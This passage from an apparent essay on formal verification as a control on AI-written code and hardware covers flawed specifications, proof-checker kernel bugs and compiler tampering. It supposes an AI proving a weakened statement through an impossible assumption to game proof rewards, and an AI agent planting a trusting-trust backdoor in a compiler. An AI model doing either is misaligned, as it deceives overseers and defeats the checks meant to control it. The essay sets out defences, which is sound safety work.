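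### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even without physical surprises, the model or the specification can be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checker cannot determine whether the model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in this area, but their examples are good.

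In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper on the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions written by the leading models tested scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program. A proof about such a description could be valid and still not be a reliable guide to how the software behaves.

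Errors in specifications can be harder to notice. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator wrote it in the proof language Lean and declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The same trick would work on the keypad lock. An AI could keep its secret code, 7391, and add the assumption that nobody ever enters it. Every step of the proof would then be correct. The AI wouldn't need a hidden aim to do this, because an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken a statement it cannot prove.

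The assumption must appear in the theorem's statement or in a definition that the statement uses. A reviewer must read those closely but can skip the proof, which is typically about 600,000 lines long for one of Claude's October programs. The reviewer should be a person, or at least not an AI working alone. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

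AI also finds more mistakes when people write down the rule that the code should follow. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its programmers often never wrote down. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found eight of the bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct, and all 21 when researchers told it the rule each time. With the rules, ordinary code review found 20 bugs instead of 11. Newer models may need less help, since Mythos 5.2 found 15 by code review without the rules, though some of the models remembered the older bugs from training.

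The code-review method also found a previously unknown flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks firmware before running it. The flaw, in the update process, could have let the chip run unverified firmware. The finding is good evidence that AI can help protect a safeguard. The flaw also shows why the choice of specification matters, because a chip can load unauthorised firmware without crashing.

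Some tasks don't require anyone to write a new specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that translates programs from one proof language to another and automatically generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, using the original program as the standard. Like equivalence checking, this method misses any mistake already in the original.

### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers are software too, and people increasingly rely on them for proofs that nobody can read. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he supplied about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in other languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely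 to be in another.

That is a good defence against accidents. In July, though, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a false statement, from which Lean would accept any theorem. The developers say they released a fix one hour after his report, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

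A second, independently written checker, nanoda, did not have that bug but had an unrelated one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. OscarD's objection to failure statistics would suggest that someone who knew about both flaws could defeat the two checkers together. Using two checkers still made the attack harder, since Kumar needed two bugs instead of one.

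Another researcher had found a different kernel bug a few days earlier with help from an OpenAI model, although Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that it did not affect the recommended way of checking suspicious proofs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that the developers fixed three more kernel bugs in September, which AI had helped to find. The fixes probably made the kernel safer, but five such bugs in two months suggest that it has not yet been fully examined, even though it is small.

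The false Collatz result attracted attention because a real one would have astonished mathematicians. A false proof that a lock is secure could go unnoticed because the result would surprise nobody. An owner should therefore keep the proof file and recheck it whenever the developers fix a bug in the proof checker.

The proof system also includes software outside the kernel. Ten AI agents wrote and proved a Lean version of zlib, a common compression library, and the blogger behind kirancodes then had Claude look for bugs in it. Claude found two, one in code that no specification covered and one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs the finished program. It found no bugs in the proved part, which supports Kleppmann, but an attacker can target the other parts.

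AI now also writes checking tools. Normal Computing, a chip start-up, used it in early 2026 to produce software for verifying circuits. If such a tool reports that there is no way to open a lock without a licence, the report could be false because of a bug or sabotage in the tool. The owner does not have to trust the tool if it also writes out a proof that a small, separately written checker can test. Many programs that solve large logic problems already produce such proofs. A circuit simulator cannot easily produce one, so the owner needs to compare its results with those of an unrelated simulator.

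### A compiler that hides its own alteration

People write programs as readable source code, and a compiler turns this into the instructions that a processor runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how someone could rig a compiler to add malicious instructions that don't appear in the source code.

1. He changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
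2. He makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He removes both changes from the source code.

The source code now shows nothing wrong, but compiling it with the official compiler produces another altered compiler, so the secret password survives every new version.

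An AI agent that maintained a company's compiler could do the same to the keypad lock. The lock's source code would be clean, and a proof about it would be valid, but the compiled program would open the lock for 7391. Nobody has reported an AI doing this.

One defence is to prove the compiled program correct instead of the source code, as Claude did in October. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86 processors, which are far more common in servers. Leip notes that working on the compiled program avoids having to assume the compiler has no bugs. The proof would fail if the compiler had added a secret code, whatever its source looked like.

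The proof checker is itself a compiled program, so an altered compiler could still make it accept one particular false proof. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a remedy that uses a second compiler.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result will differ from the suspect compiler, because the two translate programs differently, but it should behave as the source code says.
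2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The files will be identical if the suspect compiler is unaltered and always produces the same output from the same source, but will differ if it contains Thompson's alteration. The second compiler can be slow and full of unrelated bugs, as long as it does not contain the same alteration.

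Wheeler's method would fail if one AI model had altered both compilers. A simple way to avoid this is to use an old compiler as one of the two. A compiler from 2010 may contain mistakes or human sabotage, but if the stored copy is intact, no present-day language model can have tampered with it. For the same reason, it helps to run the checker on an old computer as well as a new one. A successful comparison shows only that the compiler matches its source code, just as a successful scan shows only that a chip matches its design, so someone still has to read the source code.

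### What has to come from somewhere else

Kleppmann's reply therefore works only if a few things do not come from the constrained model or its relatives.

| Part | What it must do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | State what the device must never do, with every assumption | One sentence for the keypad lock, perhaps a few pages for a licence check |
| Model of the hardware | Describe what the processor does with each instruction | Thousands of lines, but many users can share it |
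| Checker | Reject every invalid proof | A few hundred lines for the smallest |
| Compiler and computer for the checker | Run the checker faithfully | Large, but they can be old |
| Final comparison | Show that the installed device is the one in the proof | Quick for firmware, difficult for circuits |

Public models of processors already exist. The Ethereum Foundation describes a project that used proofs to check parts of a circuit-like system against the RISC-V instruction set. It lists what readers still have to trust, including a public RISC-V model that an outside group maintains, the tools that translate the model into Lean, and the theorem statements with their assumptions. An AI company could use the same model, which would be hard for its own AI to alter unnoticed.

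The checker can be very small. One for Metamath, a simple proof language, takes about 350 lines of Python, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. The Python interpreter is far larger, but an owner can run the checker on several unrelated interpreters. Simpler checkers usually need longer proofs, but length matters less when an AI writes the proofs.

If the specification, the checker and the relevant part of the processor model came to 5,000 lines, a careful reader at 100 lines an hour would need 50 hours to read them. Three people could each read everything separately in a few weeks. At the same pace, one person would need about 1,000 years to read the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote in October.

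This would suit a small program such as the licence check in a chip's firmware. AI agents could also keep improving the circuits around Petrie's security blocks, as long as they supplied a new proof after every change and people controlled the checker. That would remove much of the work of checking each change by hand. But a proof can't establish how sensitive an alarm should be or ensure that an operator responds to it.

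Firmware is also easier than a circuit to check against its proved version. An inspector can compare the installed file with the proved one in seconds, if the inspector can read it without relying on software that the AI controls. For a circuit, someone has to match the layout of sample chips to the design, which is still an open research problem. Until it is solved, the owner of a proved circuit has to trust the factory, as well as a physical model that may leave out undiscovered effects similar to Rowhammer.
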